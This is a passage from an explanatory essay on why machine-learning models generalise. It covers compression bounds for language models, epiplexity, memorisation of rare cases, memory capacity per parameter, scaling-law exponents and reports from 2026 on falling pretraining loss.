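Bounds are harder to prove for language models, partly because the tokens of a document depend on each other. Lotfi and colleagues published their first one in 2023, counting each document as a single example. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, it guaranteed an average loss of at most 12.1 bits per token. Guessing evenly among the 50,257 possible tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and an ordinary model of this size has a loss of between four and five. In 2024 they found a way to count every token as an example, which gave informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. But these bounds apply to new continuations of passages in the training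 text, which is a weaker guarantee than one for new documents.

Finzi and colleagues asked in 2025 why larger language models should generalise better when they also have more weights to describe. Their bound depends on the number of weights per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded to a few bits. If developers increase weights and text in proportion, the number of weights per token stays the same, and Finzi and colleagues found that the other two quantities shrink. On the false assumption that tokens are independent, rounding alone would reduce the Occam bound for Chinchilla from about 0.53 at 16 bits per weight to 0.26 at 4 bits.

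That bound is still loose, because a model that sees its training text only once has almost no gap in practice between training and test performance. The bounds do show that some large language models have descriptions much shorter than any list of their training text, but the shortest description of such a model could be far shorter than any these methods find.

### Structure for a learner with limited time

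Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, so the pseudorandom boxes count as simple even though no practical learner could predict them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computation. Among the programs that run within a set time, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data. The information in that program is the data's *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. The bits the program leaves unexplained are the data's *time-bounded entropy*. If the straight line through the ten measurements was the best such program, the data had 20 bits of structure and 15 of noise.

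For the pseudorandom boxes, no program within the limit predicts the labels better than guessing, so the labels have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, like coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues give more ordinary examples of data with little to learn from, such as configuration files full of random keys and animal photographs with shuffled pixels.

A large model can also be useful when a short rule generates the data. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a rule a few lines long, and shapes emerge that travel and collide in predictable ways. A learner with unlimited time would run the rule, but one without enough time for that does better with a catalogue of the shapes and their behaviour, which takes more room than the rule. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from their short rules and from games against itself, but it needed a large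 network to play at a superhuman level.

This largely reconciles the argument from physics with Vapnik. The world could run on a few short laws even if the best predictor that anyone has the computing power to run is enormous. It also means that whether a domain is simple depends on how much computation is available. More computation could make a domain simpler if it let the learner run a rule that was previously too demanding.

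Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the total information is the same for an observer with unlimited computing power. They compare this to cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. GPT-2's trouble with reversed sentences could therefore come from the difficulty of the computation rather than a bias towards human languages.

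In practice the researchers estimate epiplexity from the loss curves of actual networks, and one of their methods uses the same area as Marty and colleagues. The estimate therefore depends on the network as well as the time limit. The researchers point out that a high value does not guarantee good performance on a particular new task, because the structure a model absorbs may be irrelevant to that task.

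### Why rare cases reward memorising

Much of the information needed for prediction has no structure to discover. The English past-tense rule "add -ed" covers thousands of verbs and extends to new ones, but irregular forms such as "went" and "bought" have to be learned separately, because knowing one doesn't help with the other. Storing the rule takes the same space however many verbs follow it, while each exception takes extra space.

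Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner facing many such facts must memorise examples it has seen only once to reach the lowest possible error. Suppose a learner has 10,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all cases follow a rule that the learner has found. Another 40 percent come from 4,000 rare types, each of which makes up one case in 10,000 and has a label that nothing else predicts. The last 10 percent are flukes that never recur. About 1,470 of the rare types will appear exactly once in the training data, along with 1,000 flukes, and the learner can't tell them apart.

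A learner that memorises all of these labels gets about 12 percent of new cases wrong. One that treats every label it has seen only once as a possible fluke gets about 20 percent wrong, because it has to guess on rare types it has already met. The memorised flukes are useless but harmless. In the linear models of Bartlett and colleagues, fitting noise was at best harmless, but here a learner that avoided fitting it would also lose useful information.

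The argument depends on how the rare cases are distributed. If each rare type made up only a billionth of all cases, almost none would recur, and memorising them would gain almost nothing. If a rule covered them, the learner could find the rule instead of memorising each case.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who had led the random-label experiments, tested the argument on photographs. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the training images, and for each image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. If only the networks that had trained on an image classified it correctly, they must have memorised it. The same comparison showed which test images each training image helped the networks classify. In CIFAR-100, about 1,000 of the 50,000 training images were both memorised and clearly helpful for particular test images. Removing them lowered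 test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 images at random.

Many of the helpful images were near-duplicates of the test images they helped with. Memorising helps more with such a dataset than it might with the pictures a photographer takes day to day, so part of the benefit comes from how people collected the images. The removal experiment still shows that networks gain accuracy from examples that none of their rules would have covered.

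### Bits per parameter

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, where any prediction better than chance has to come from memory. As they added more strings, the amount each model stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from 3.5 to 3.8. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for facts about invented people, which a model had to recall in answer to questions.

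On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues' models memorised particular passages until they had nearly reached their capacity. With more text, the models stored less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Double descent appeared at about the point when the data exceeded the model's capacity, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' rule that test error peaks when a model can only just fit its training data.

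At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could hold about 250 billion bits, or 0.18 bits for each token of its training text. If it needs about 2.7 bits per token to encode that text, as it does for Wikipedia, then storing everything it fails to predict would take about fifteen times its capacity. So it can't have memorised more than a small part of the text. But 250 billion bits could hold more than 12 billion separate facts at 20 bits each, and the vocabulary of a language, at a million bits, would take up a negligible part of this.

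### How fast errors fall

Rules and facts lead to different learning curves. If a learner estimates the weight threshold for stacking boxes from m training boxes whose weights are spread evenly, the gap between the heaviest safe box and the lightest unsafe one is about 2/m of the weight range. Putting the threshold in the middle of that gap misclassifies about 1/(2m) of new boxes on average, so ten times the data means a tenth of the errors. When labels are free of noise, a rule with a few parameters generally improves at about this rate.

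Vapnik's forest figures improved more slowly. The error fell from about 14 percent to 2 percent as the data grew 33-fold, and at a rate of 1/m it would have fallen to 0.4. If the error is proportional to 1/m^a, then

a = ln(14/2) / ln(500,000/15,000) ≈ 0.55.

Two points can't establish that the error follows a power law, but they are far from what we would expect if the learner were fitting the few parameters of the true rule.

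A short rule can produce the same exponent, though, if the learner cannot express it. For the airline's bags, the best staircase with k steps is wrong on 1/(4k) of bags, and locating the steps from m examples adds an error roughly proportional to k/m. The best k therefore grows in proportion to √m, and the total error falls as 1/√m, an exponent of 0.5. If the learner could draw diagonal lines, its error on the same bags would fall as 1/m.

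A map with no short rule behind it can also give an exponent of 0.5. Suppose a learner labels each patch of forest by copying the nearest known patch. It makes mistakes mainly along the borders between types of tree, in a strip about as wide as the distance between known patches. On a flat surface with m known patches, that distance shrinks as 1/√m, so the error rate does too. An exponent near one half is therefore equally compatible with a hidden straight line and with an irregular forest map of Colorado.

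### A scaling law for language

For language models, researchers fit formulas called *scaling laws* to the losses of many trained models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best known in 2022, the year they trained Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the average loss per token in natural-logarithm units, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. With Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

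1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Doubling the text reduces the last term from 0.163 to 0.134, and the total from 1.94 to 1.91. Halving the last term would take about 12 times as much text, whereas a rate of 1/m would need only twice as much. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the published numbers fitted DeepMind's data poorly. With their corrected exponent for text, 0.37, halving the term would take about 7 times as much text.

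The formula also allows a rough estimate of how much Chinchilla learned. If its loss during training followed the last term, the area between the curve and its final level is

D × 0.163 × 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.063 D,

which comes to about 130 billion bits, or 1.8 per weight. The corrected numbers give about 90 billion. This is only an order of magnitude, because the formula describes the final losses of separate models and not the course of one training run. Still, it is about a tenth of the space that the weights take up at 16 bits each, and within the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. The area grows as D^0.72, more slowly than the number of weights if developers increase both in proportion. Larger models then hold less information per weight, which is how Finzi and colleagues account for their losing less when someone rounds the weights.

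### Rare skills or many dimensions

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn a large number of separate skills, from the most often needed to the rarest. Suppose the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model that has learned the first n skills fails where it needs any of the others, and those cases add up to a share proportional to 1/n^a. A model can learn a skill only after meeting it some number of times, so with D tokens it learns about D^(1/(1+a)) skills. Its avoidable loss therefore falls as

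1/D^(a/(1+a)).

The average loss declines smoothly even if the model acquires each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on some individual tokens drop abruptly as models grew.

The theory also relates the two exponents in the scaling law. An exponent of 0.28 for text requires a to be 0.39. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of weights, the exponent for weights should also be 0.39, which is fairly close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34. With the corrected numbers, the theory predicts an exponent of almost 0.6 for weights, but the fitted value is 0.35. Either the estimates of the exponents need more work or the simple version of the theory is wrong.

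Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan had offered a geometric explanation in 2020, which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues later extended from the number of weights to the amount of data. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways. With m examples, the distance between neighbours shrinks as 1/m^(1/d). A network that joins neighbouring points with straight pieces, like the lines drawn through points on the sine curve, makes an error proportional to the square of that distance. For many measures of loss, the loss goes up with the square of the error, so it falls as

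1/m^(4/d).

Exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 would then correspond to 14 and 11 dimensions. That is very few for something as varied as text, but researchers can't check these figures because they have no agreed way to count the dimensions of text.

Michaud's account fits Vapnik's view of the world because it implies that there are always more separate things to learn. On the geometric account, the network learns slowly because it interpolates between examples, even though the function behind them could be as short as sin x. A learner that had the formula would need only a few points. Both accounts may hold for different parts of the same text, with facts about minor towns behaving like rare skills and the tone of a review like a position in a space. Under either account, one cannot infer the complexity of a domain from the exponent alone.

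### The losses of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's *base models*, which are models before the later training that turns them into assistants. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most of modern AI as making use of one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, through 0.91 for GPT-4, to below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37 percent at a loss of 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76.

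*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It compares the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law like Hoffmann and colleagues', each doubling of text and weights lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in both would have slowed the decline.

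Part of the change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI changing how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. A model that uses longer tokens has a higher loss per token even if it compresses the text equally well. OpenAI also concedes that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the corresponding curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the loss falls over time there too.

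A more mundane explanation for the speed, proposed in a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied the accumulated research and unused computing power almost at once. That fits Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. The comment calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming certainty.

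The code sample was the same throughout, so the acceleration can't reflect a change in the code's complexity. Each lower loss does reduce the upper limit on how unpredictable the code is. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 showed that almost a quarter of the bits GPT-3.5 needed were avoidable. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges.

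We can't tell from the record whether the newer models found shorter rules or stored more facts, because the loss, like the middle column of Delétang and colleagues' results, leaves out the length of the model. A model that has learned a general principle of program design might improve by the same amount as one that has memorised the functions of another thousand software libraries.

The record counts against treating slow progress as evidence that a domain is complex. If the drop in 2026 is real, much of the earlier slow progress on code came from how OpenAI was training its models, just as the slow progress on the airline's bags came from a learner that could draw only staircases. Someone who looked only at the years from 2022 to 2025 could have concluded that the models had learned nearly all the regularities in code and that only rare details were left.
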